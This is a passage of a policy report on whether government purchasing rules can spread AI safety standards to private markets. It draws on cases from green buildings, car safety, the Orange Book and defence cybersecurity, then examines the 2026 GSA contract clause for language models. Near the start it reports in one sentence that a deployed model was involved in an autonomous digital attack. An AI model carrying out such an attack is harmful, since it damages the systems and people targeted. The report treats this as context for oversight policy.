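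Outside defence, the division is often less sharp. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which businesses also buy. The service was authorized under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services. Agencies and businesses get nearly the same version, and security requirements should spread easily because companies also want their data kept safe. But a service's security approval is weak evidence of how the model behaves. One of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks before the release.

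Anthropic's civilian offering falls somewhere in between, because government users get a general model inside a separate product, Claude for Government. In September 2026 the company added Fable 5.1, a model from its general range, to that platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). When the platform became generally available, a command-line coding tool and a version of Claude for Microsoft 365 were only in early access there, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available*. Anthropic could add activity logs just for agencies, but changing Fable's training just for them would require making another model.

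Vendors still offer nominal prices like those of the 2025 deals, which can leave G too small to pay for an expensive requirement. In September 2026, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer to federal agencies by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). The same month, OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement that waives its licence fee for federal, state, local and tribal governments and halves their usage charges. The fee is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, so an agency with 10,000 users saves $1.8 million a year.

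### Getting vendors to move together

The share of private sales that a vendor loses also depends on its competitors. If a vendor makes its chatbot refuse more requests for dangerous information, customers who find the refusals annoying can switch to a rival, unless all the rivals have made the same change.

In the second row of the earlier table, the vendor would lose 0.5 percent of its private sales by applying the requirement to everyone, so it built a separate version. Suppose that loss falls to 0.05 percent, or $10 million, once every competitor applies the requirement to everyone too. The vendor would then earn $70 million with one version and $50 million with a separate version. Every vendor would be better off with one version if the others did the same, but none would want to go first. A government requirement that applies to all bidders doesn't automatically solve this, because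 each vendor may still expect its rivals to build separate versions. The government would make a single version more likely by adopting a public standard that private customers also recognize and ask for.

A similar deadlock can arise between vendors and the people they need, such as independent testers. Testers may not train staff for a new kind of AI evaluation until vendors want it, while vendors won't commit to an evaluation that hardly anyone can carry out. Economists call this "excess inertia". Simcoe and Toffel argue that government orders can break such a deadlock by guaranteeing early demand and showing everyone which standard to prepare for. They cite earlier research finding that government purchases of vehicles that run on either petrol or ethanol led more local filling stations to stock ethanol. Their own study of green building in California, described in the next section, found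 this kind of spillover.

They also describe how a government's choice can change what private customers want. It might draw attention to a little-known standard, or reassure buyers who can't judge a vendor's claims themselves. But customers could also conclude that the government is doing enough about the problem and stop worrying about it.

Simcoe and Toffel advise caution in applying their results to markets where the government buys little, where buyers get few direct benefits, or where standards and technology are already mature. The government buys little of the AI sold, but methods of testing advanced models are still developing, so it could influence which become common. The direct benefits to buyers depend on the requirement. A company gains from a chatbot that doesn't leak its records, but it gains much less from a developer's work on preventing catastrophic misuse, which mostly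 protects other people.

### What happens just above the minimum

A common standard can also reduce safety if it gives careful vendors a reason to do less. Imagine five vendors that spend 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 days testing each new model. A government then sets a minimum of 50 days, and private customers start treating any model that meets it as safe. The two least careful vendors increase their testing to 50 days. The other three find that extra testing no longer wins them customers and cut back to 50. All five vendors now meet the minimum, up from three, but total testing has fallen from 300 days to 250.

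Simcoe and Toffel raise the possibility that a sharp cutoff in environmental purchasing rules could leave products bunched just above it. They think this is especially likely if the government adopts a voluntary standard written by firms that hope to avoid stricter regulation. An agency that took its minimum from a standard drafted by AI developers would run the same risk, particularly if most developers already met it.

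One way to limit the damage is to keep rewarding vendors for exceeding the minimum. The recycled-materials programme that Chiappinelli and colleagues studied tells agencies to buy the product with the highest recycled content practicable. The researchers think this design helps explain the gains they found, because companies that are behind have to catch up and the leaders have to keep improving. An agency buying AI could similarly set a minimum amount of testing and give points for more. It would have to score the quality of the tests as well as the number of days, or vendors would have an incentive to run long tests that are easy to pass.

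## What happened when governments bought to a standard in other markets?

Governments have written standards into their purchases for decades, so there is a record to check the theory against. Some of those standards reached private customers and others never did. For one standard, the government suspended the main enforcement step before it began.

### Green buildings in California

The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, has run the LEED certificate for environmentally friendly buildings since 1998. A developer registers a project, earns points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land, and gets the certificate if the finished building has enough points. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had a green building ordinance, and most covered only the city's own buildings. Irvine, for example, required certification for new public buildings over 5,000 square feet.

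Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in such cities registered more projects as a result. Because the adopting cities were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the rest, the researchers grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how green the residents were. They then compared adopters only with non-adopters in the same group. The four largest cities had no counterparts and dropped out, as did Oakland, Berkeley and Ventura. That left 26 adopting cities and 180 controls. The two sets were also similar in ways that the researchers hadn't matched on, including income, education and solar installations.

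Adopting cities gained 2.1 more private registrations than their controls for each year their policy was in force. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30 percent increase, but that figure compares a yearly gain with the average city's total for all of 2001 to 2008, which was 7.4. A city whose policy had run for three years would have gained about six registrations, nearly as many as the average city had in all eight years.

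The policies also led to 0.56 more government registrations a year, so there were almost four extra private buildings for every extra public one. The effect is surprisingly large, so these cities may have been about to build green anyway.

The estimate is right only if, among cities of similar size and greenness, adopting a policy was unrelated to anything else that drives private green building. This assumption would fail if a mayor who adopted the policy also sped up permits for green projects. To guard against that, Simcoe and Toffel looked at 80 cities without a policy that bordered a city with one, since a mayor has no control over a neighbouring city's permits. Compared with 291 controls of their own, these neighbours gained 0.15 private registrations a year, or about 12 percent.

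The researchers also followed each city over time to control for permanent differences between cities. Registrations sped up after adoption in both groups, but the result was statistically significant only for the neighbours. The sample of 26 adopting cities could easily have been too small to detect a real effect. Registrations in those cities had not been pulling ahead before the policies began, which makes it somewhat less likely that an existing trend explains the increase.

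Local expertise seems to explain much of the spread. Architects, contractors and other professionals can take an exam to become accredited in LEED. Adopting cities gained 9.2 more accredited professionals a year than their controls, an increase of 22 percent, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. In neighbouring cities the increase was about 10 percent. These professionals work across city boundaries, so an architect who took the exam to win a contract for Irvine's library could use the same knowledge on an office block in the next town.

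Simcoe and Toffel tested two other explanations and found support for neither. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, where more people would have wanted it. If they had worked by making established suppliers cheaper, they should have had more effect in small cities, where suppliers face less competition.

The researchers then looked for signs of the deadlock described earlier, in which developers and suppliers each wait for the other to move. Cities without a policy had more accredited professionals nearby when more cities 25 to 50 miles away had adopted one, and this led to more private registrations. In the other direction, each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. A deadlock is possible only if both effects exist, but they don't prove there was one.

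Private developers also had good reasons to want the certificate. The extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, and certified buildings rented for 3 to 5 percent more. Government was also a large customer, with 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, which is one reason Simcoe and Toffel are cautious about markets where government buys little.

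The study measured how widely the certificate spread, not how much energy the buildings saved. Evidence on running costs is mixed, partly because LEED rewards design features more than measured energy use. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if developers earned it by following a testing procedure, whatever the results.

### Facial recognition in China

The Californian cities offered suppliers a guaranteed market. Chinese police forces also offered their suppliers huge quantities of data that the companies could use to improve their other products.

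*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. This software needs to be trained on many images of faces, which the police have. One contract with a police department in Heilongjiang Province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company that trains an algorithm on such data may be able to adapt the algorithm for a shop that wants to track its customers.

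The researchers identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and linked them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the software that each company registered with the government, as Chinese law requires, and used a machine-learning model to sort it by intended customer. To separate the effect of data from the other benefits of a government contract, such as money, reputation and political connections, they compared companies that won their first police contract in an area with many surveillance cameras per person to companies that won theirs in an area with few.

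Over the next three years, companies with access to more data produced about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 percent on their earlier output. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9 percent. The benefit of the data evidently outweighed any loss of engineers from commercial projects to police work.

Companies in areas with few cameras also increased their commercial output after winning a contract, by nearly six products over three years. This larger increase is harder to interpret, because companies that win police contracts differ from those that don't. Comparing contract winners in areas with many cameras to those in areas with few is more reliable. The companies that got more data were older and better funded, but the two groups' software output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The model that sorted products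 by customer was right only about 72 percent of the time in tests, but the results held up when the researchers counted only products it had classified with more confidence.

The study counts products released, not sales, so it doesn't show what private customers bought. The spillover came from police buying surveillance, not from a safety standard, and it brought more surveillance software to the commercial market. *AI-tocracy*, a companion paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition. Government purchasing can change a private market whether or not its purpose is good for the public.

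This case is useful for AI safety because of its mechanism. A government that only demands better testing adds to the developer's costs. If it also provides something the developer can use across its whole business, such as expertise in biological weapons for designing tests, it lowers the cost of making every version safer, regardless of how much the government buys.

### Safer cars, and the laws that followed

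In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration to set safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought. The next year the agency issued 17 standards, to apply from the 1967 models. They covered features such as padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, brakes with two separate circuits, and steering columns designed to collapse in a crash instead of being pushed into the driver's chest.

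The federal government bought well under 1 percent of new American cars, yet many of the safety features it required soon appeared in cars sold to the public. Two-circuit brakes, for example, were standard on American cars by the 1967 model year. The economics of car production help explain why. A manufacturer that has redesigned a steering column for the government saves little by continuing to make the old one, and running two designs down the same assembly line complicates production. Most of the features cost little per car at that scale, and few customers would have refused to buy a car because its dashboard was padded.

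Manufacturers also faced pressure unrelated to federal orders. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, made car safety a national issue, and Congress held hearings on the industry. In September 1966, as the 1967 models were reaching showrooms, President Johnson signed a law that let the government set safety standards for all new cars. A manufacturer finishing its designs that year could see that the government might soon require in all new cars what it wanted for its own fleet.

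The 1966 law gave officials only until the end of January 1967 to issue the first general standards, and told them to base these on existing standards, so they drew heavily on the purchasing list. Most of the new standards took effect in January 1968. From then on, a manufacturer could no longer avoid a requirement by giving up federal sales. Purchasing had probably brought some features to market sooner, and it gave regulators a list that manufacturers had already begun to meet, but only the law required every manufacturer to include the features.

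Airbags are a weaker case for purchasing. General Motors had offered them in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag. The order gave Ford a reason to produce the system and let the government see how airbags performed in real crashes. But it was less than 0.1 percent of a year's American car sales, and Ford could put airbags in the government's Tempos without changing the ones it sold to other buyers.

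In 1984 the Department of Transportation required manufacturers to phase in automatic protection for people in the front seats, starting with the 1987 models. They could comply with airbags or with seat belts that fastened themselves, and many began with the belts, which were cheaper. Public opinion then shifted, and by 1990 Chrysler had made driver airbags standard in all the cars it built in the United States and was advertising them. A 1991 law required airbags for the driver and front passenger in every new car from September 1997. The federal purchase of cars with airbags may have helped to show that airbags worked, but regulation and changing customer demand did far more to spread them.

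### The Orange Book

Computer security is a closer parallel to AI than cars are, because an ordinary buyer can't easily tell a secure system from an insecure one. Around 1970 the US armed forces wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time without secrets leaking between them. The government first paid contractors to develop such systems, but in the late 1970s it decided instead to publish security criteria and test commercial products against them. A centre within the National Security Agency issued the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) describes the goal as helping government procurement, with the promise of benefiting the entire industry.

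The criteria divided products into classes, from D, for systems that met the requirements of no higher class, up to A1. A C2 system let users decide who could read their files and recorded what users did. From B1 upwards, the system labelled information by its level of secrecy and stopped anyone, even the file's owner, from passing it to a person without clearance. Classes B2 to A1 required increasingly rigorous design.

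Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the criteria, recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that officials expected vendors to reach C2 quickly, add labels to reach B1 and then build the really secure systems. They also assumed that businesses would want the labels. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above.

The evaluation itself was part of the trouble. An early draft of the criteria had named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2, but the evaluators gave it only C1 in 1984, apparently because it didn't guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones. Vendors and evaluators later argued about the meaning of basic terms, and an online forum set up to discuss the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also asked for design documents that the criteria didn't clearly require at the lower classes.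 Vendors hired people to write these documents, though their own engineers had no use for them.

The evaluations were also slow. By 1990 the centre was completing about five a year, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1991 report on computer security. It had rated 20 products in seven years by late October 1990. "We don't speed things up," one staff member told the committee that wrote the report. Many evaluators had little experience of complex systems, and a rating often came out after the vendor had already replaced the product.

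Agencies that needed computers couldn't wait for rated ones, so they bought unrated ones. The committee examined 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989. Five had no security requirements, and only 13 called for products that met the official standards. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming products were available. Vendors also challenged strict requirements on the grounds that they limited competition. Agencies could leave the requirement out or ignore it, so they didn't need formal waivers. As the National Academies chapter notes, vendors had little incentive to seek a rating when the lack of one didn't noticeably hurt their sales.

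Private demand was weak too. Businesses associated the Orange Book with the military and found its language hard to follow. One customer told a sales representative that he didn't need what the Orange Book required, then listed several of its requirements in his own words. A vendor that introduced a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same from every vendor. Some of the criteria were also poorly suited to businesses. Lipner recounts a naval experiment in which an email system built on the rules for labelled information proved almost unusable.

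The most secure products fared worst commercially. Digital Equipment, a leading computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consultancy. These were separate products for a few demanding customers, and even the government bought too few of them to keep vendors interested.

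The basic level, C2, did much better. A 1987 directive required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. Officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations across all classes rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so private customers got the same features as the government. As the three-option model would suggest, C2 spread because it cost little to include in the ordinary product and few customers minded having it.

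So the Orange Book only partly failed, contrary to the common view. Passwords, file permissions and activity logs are now ordinary features of operating systems. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. That seems likely for at least some, since businesses were also connecting more people to shared machines. It's also unclear how much protection the evaluations provided. When independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The evaluators had checked security features and paperwork, while attackers looked for programming mistakes.

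The centre evaluated only American vendors' products. Other countries created their own schemes, so vendors that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. They lost years to duplicated work that had little to do with security. At the end of the 1990s, an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the American and European criteria.

In another federal programme of the same period, the government did place orders. The National Security Agency worked with several companies to design a secure telephone, the STU-III, and the price of secure communications fell from more than $10,000 per unit to about $2,000. A secure phone is useless unless the person at the other end has one, so the Defense Department bought several thousand and planned to lend most of them to its contractors. This solved the problem of who would buy first, which the Orange Book had left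 to the market.

### Cybersecurity rules for defence contractors

The Orange Book covered the security of products. The Defense Department later turned to the security of its suppliers, which keep military designs and other sensitive information on their own computers. Protecting AI models from theft similarly depends on security across the developer's whole company.

At first the department required contractors to follow a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, but relied on their own declarations that they had done so. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors, which found that they weren't meeting many of the controls, including some of the most basic. The sample was small, but the result persuaded the department that a signed declaration didn't guarantee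 compliance.

The department then introduced three levels of checking: a self-assessment by the supplier, a review of its security plan by officials, and an on-site inspection. It also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which suppliers would have to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. Suppliers objected to the cost and to the role of private assessors. In a revised plan, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085.

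The department estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. These figures leave out the cost of installing the security controls. A small machine shop that made a profit of $50,000 a year from defence work would keep $35,700 after a self-assessment but only $13,000 after outside certification, and might reasonably decide to make parts for someone else. The difference would barely affect a company with $50 million in defence profits.

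The final rule, issued in September 2025, set out four phases, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). The first began that November and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside certification for many suppliers was to follow in November 2026.

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements before it took effect. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the official reasons as prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. Government research had suggested that the rule would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026). The fear of losing bidders, a risk economists had pointed out in green purchasing, was enough to stop the requirement.

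The underlying security rules remain in force, so contractors must still protect sensitive information, and the department can still require self-assessments (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). Officials also carry out some evaluations themselves. But most suppliers are back to vouching for their own security, the arrangement the 2019 audit discredited.

The department asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which isn't surprising from contractors affected by the programme. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued that the programme relied too much on assessments at a single point in time, which is a fair criticism of any certificate for a system that changes every month. In an August article, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie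 Arrington, who previously held the same post, opposed any loosening of the standard. In October the task force reviewing the programme set out short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

There is little direct evidence of how these rules affected private customers. CMMC doesn't apply to contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf products, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), so makers of ordinary products don't need certification for those sales. A contractor can also keep government information on a separate, better-protected network and leave the rest of its business unchanged. But better security also protects a company's own secrets, which gives it some reason to use the same controls everywhere.

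Schoemaker is more optimistic. He argues that the government's importance as a customer made NIST's cybersecurity framework a de facto standard worldwide, and that companies often extend federal requirements to their commercial business. The framework is popular, but that may have more to do with its usefulness than with federal contracts. It is free, and any company worried about hackers can follow as much of it as it likes. The government suspended compulsory outside certification, the part of the system that depended most on purchasing power.

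### Comparing the cases

The government's share of purchases doesn't explain these results very well. The government bought a tiny share of cars in the 1960s, yet several features it required in them became common before the law made them mandatory. A large share may have helped in California, but developers there also earned higher rents from certified buildings. Many certified their private offices, though they could easily have built ordinary ones. Suppliers' ability to make a separate version for the government is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when private customers don't want what the government requires.

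Even government agencies struggled with requirements that were hard to check. Slow evaluations encouraged agencies to buy unrated computers, and a shortage of assessors helped halt CMMC. An AI standard that relies on a few skilled evaluators could face similar problems.

These are a handful of well-known cases, and only the studies of LEED and Chinese facial recognition have control groups. Regulation also followed purchasing in two of the markets. A statewide green building policy took effect in California in 2009, only a few years after many cities had adopted theirs, and laws on car safety came almost at once. It's impossible to know how far either standard would have spread through government purchasing alone.

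The table lists each of the two car programmes and each of the two main levels of the Orange Book separately, because their results were so different. Entries for which no measurement exists are judgments based on the histories above.

| Case | Government share | Value to private buyers | Ease of a separate version | Checkability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEED in California | Large: 26% of US maintenance and repair construction | High: better rents | Easy | Good for design features, weaker for energy savings | Spread to private buildings and neighbouring cities |
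| Facial recognition in China | Not measured | High for businesses that wanted the software | Easy, but companies could reuse data and algorithms | No safety standard to check | More commercial products |
| Car safety features, 1960s | Well under 1% | Modest, at low cost | Hard for built-in parts | Good | Many features spread early; law made them universal |
| Airbags, 1980s | Under 0.1% | Low at first, high later | Easy | Good | Little spread until regulation and demand grew |
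| Orange Book, class C2 | Minority of the market | Moderate | Possible, but little reason to | Slow and disputed | Features became common |
| Orange Book, class B2 and above | Main customer, but with few orders | Very low | Easy | Very slow | Most products disappeared |
| CMMC | High for specialist defence suppliers, low for others | Moderate | Fairly easy, with a separate network | Self-assessment unreliable, outside assessment expensive | Outside certification suspended; private effect unknown |

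## What do governments now require of AI vendors?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which set safety standards for federal cars in the 1960s, now has a contract clause on large language models. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026, and is the closest thing the United States has to a standard government contract for AI.

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that applies to a whole class of contracts and was made without formal rulemaking first. *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the GSA memorandum that lists these deviations, lets contracting officers use new wording immediately. They may also add the clause to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment.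 A policy adopted this quickly is also easy to withdraw, so a developer has less reason to redesign a model around it than around a law.

### Who has to comply

The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or an office tool in which a language model is a material feature, and government data passes through that model. If a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems, the clause doesn't apply, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The first draft was vaguer, and in March 2026 lawyers at Wilson Sonsini couldn't tell whether it covered a company that sold sensors to an agency and licensed another company's AI to help analyse the data. Under the final text, such a company is normally exempt as long as the agency doesn't receive or use the AI.

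GSA intended the clause for the shared contracts that many agencies order from, according to Alston & Bird. One is the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated deals. GSA scheduled the update that adds the clause to this catalogue for November 6.

Deciding which companies in the supply chain the clause should bind was harder. A benefits agency's chatbot might come from an integrator, run on a cloud company's servers and use a model that a third company trained. The June draft required the terms to reach all of them, including developers with no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

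Most of the companies that commented over the summer thought this went too far, but each wanted the duties to fall on someone else. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop models. Palantir objected to answering for other companies' models, which it can't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", because developers who publish models for anyone to download may never see any government data.

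GSA ended up close to Nvidia's position. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but only if they also handle government data. The contractor must make its best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and it needs their written assurances to show that it has complied.

This is a sensible way to protect data, but it works poorly for model safety. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the developer never sees a claimant's question, the developer appears to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor. Yet only the developer can retrain the model, and it knows the most about how the model did in safety tests. The main contractor remains responsible to the agency, but it can pass on only what the developer chooses to share.

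### Deadlines, tests and penalties

A contractor has 72 hours to tell the agency about a material violation of the clause. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), set the same deadline for suspected security incidents, under a federal definition that covers threats to information and computer systems. That definition includes a leak of claimants' records but probably not a chatbot helping a user make a nerve agent, which would be a far worse failure.

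The contractor must tell the agency within seven calendar days about any material change to the model that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes answers less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects found. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. If a developer loosens a filter on November 1 and the contractor notices on November 20, the agency may not hear about it until November 27, after claimants have been using the altered chatbot for almost four weeks.

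Agencies should get more warning when a vendor replaces a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version, so that the agency can compare them. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to forward that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. How much time the agency gets then depends on the developer. Anthropic, for example, gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30.

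The government can also run its own automated tests on the product while its staff use it. It may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. GSA's March draft required the contractor to supply the testing tools, but the final text requires only that it make its best efforts to do so. The March draft didn't define "safety" or set a minimum score, so an agency could test how readily a chatbot helps with cyberattacks, or only whether it is polite.

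An agency that dislikes the results can stop using the model. Under the June draft, it could suspend use until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Under the final text, it can suspend use at any time, apparently without having to prove a fault. This is probably the strongest safety power in the clause, though a suspension protects only the agency that orders it.

The financial penalty is modest. When an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply, it can charge the vendor for decommissioning (removing the model and cleaning up afterwards). GSA capped the vendor's liability at 25 percent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. If the cap depends on the price charged, it would be 25 cents on the $1 deals that vendors offered agencies in 2025.

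For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps that the system recorded, including the sources it retrieved. GSA had wanted to require more disclosure. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators can't force developers to disclose intermediate steps. The final duty covers only steps that the system already records, and a contractor whose product lacks a required function may offer a temporary substitute while it tries to build that function. GSA also added a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is a useful caution for officials who might take a tidy log as proof that the agent behaved well.

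### The licence for "any lawful Government purpose"

Two terms in the March draft would have reduced vendors' control over how agencies use their models. One gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The other barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

Under the March draft, an agency that found a lawful way to compile files on peaceful protesters could have used a vendor's model to do so, even if the vendor's policy forbade it. The vendor would have had to switch off any filter that enforced the policy, but GSA added that the vendor wouldn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) therefore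 argued that the draft would mainly affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running.

A developer can't always separate its policies from a model's trained behavior. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that GSA hadn't defined "discretionary policies" and that developers build many safety mechanisms into a model during training. A model might refuse a request partly because of its training and partly because of the vendor's written instructions, and nobody could easily tell which had caused the refusal. The draft would also have required vendors to report any change that weakened their guardrails, even though it would have let agencies override guardrails based on company policy.

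GSA dropped both terms in June and limited the licence to the scope of the contract, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A contractors' group welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026). Will's account of the final text describes several differences from the June draft but doesn't mention the return of either term, so it seems that neither survived.

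The clause still overrides any vendor terms that conflict with it, but without the broad licence, it contains much less that a usage policy could conflict with. A vendor can't use its standard terms to avoid deleting agency data, for example, but it can probably still forbid uses that the clause doesn't mention. An agency that wants wider rights would have to negotiate them in its own contract, as the Defense Department has tried to do.

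### From neutrality to accuracy

GSA also retreated from its requirements on ideology. The March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truthfulness and neutrality. Neutrality meant that the system must not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" and the vendor must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the system's answers. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) traces these principles to President Trump's 2025 executive order and the White House guidance that followed it.

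The June draft kept the principles, and many commenters objected that they were too vague to follow. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This clause is easier to test because an agency can ask a chatbot 200 questions about benefit rules and count the wrong answers, while officials could disagree about whether an answer is ideological.

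Some of the old language remains. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies can still request documents and testing methods related to the principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried about the right to test for ideological content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to use it to pressure a vendor.

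Vendors won other changes too. By June GSA had added a cap on decommissioning costs, an exemption for trade secrets, and a rule that an agency must give written notice and time to fix a fault before terminating a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC also wanted a phased timetable, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA published it. During the summer some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts. That threat weakens GSA's bargaining position, because a vendor can leave GSA's contracts and still sell to the government.

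Most of the concessions brought the clause closer to ordinary commercial terms. The guardrail notice and the right to test for safety remained through every round, perhaps because they place little burden on vendors.

### The White House memoranda

The GSA clause carries out parts of three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget. The first, M-25-21 (April 2025), covers how agencies use AI. An agency must test a high-impact system, such as one that decides whether a claimant gets paid, and assess its likely effects before relying on it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it, and give people a way to challenge its decisions. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

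These duties fall on the agency, but it often needs the vendor's help to carry them out. GSA's March draft therefore required vendors to supply whatever the agency needed for its impact assessment. M-25-21 can affect vendors indirectly in this way, although a vendor whose chatbot only gives out opening hours may never receive such a request.

The second, M-25-22, is the purchasing memorandum the benefits agency followed in the earlier example. Its most concrete requirement is that vendors not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* connects the similar ban in GSA's March draft to this memorandum. Bradley (2026) expects the clause to indicate the direction of federal AI purchasing generally, because the memorandum applies to other agencies too.

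The third, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and put the executive order on "unbiased AI" into practice. It tells agencies what to obtain from anyone selling them a language model:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a model card or similar document, which summarizes how the model was made and tested
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers.

Agencies can ask for more detail when the use calls for it, including how the developer trained and evaluated the model. The aim is neutrality, but model cards often include safety test results, so an agency may receive information it never asked for about dangerous capabilities. Oddly, one part of the government was collecting vendors' acceptable use policies while another, in the March draft, proposed to override them.

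Under the memorandum, agencies must follow the executive order whatever GSA puts in its clause, so GSA couldn't drop the neutrality requirement entirely. The order requires an agency to give a vendor that violates neutrality a reasonable time to fix the problem, and to charge the vendor for decommissioning if the agency then ends the contract. No federal order requires a similar charge when a model turns out to be dangerous.

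### California, Europe and Canada

California requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, including AI from subcontractors, and its departments must assess the risk before they buy. These rules give departments information but don't set a minimum level of safety for the product.

Governor Newsom's 2026 order could lead to tougher requirements if the state creates the misuse certifications he asked officials to recommend and requires bidders to provide them. Even then, a company could truthfully attest to a weak policy unless the state also defined an adequate one.

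European public buyers may attach the EU model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts, but are not required to. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The rest of the contract still has to cover matters such as price and liability.

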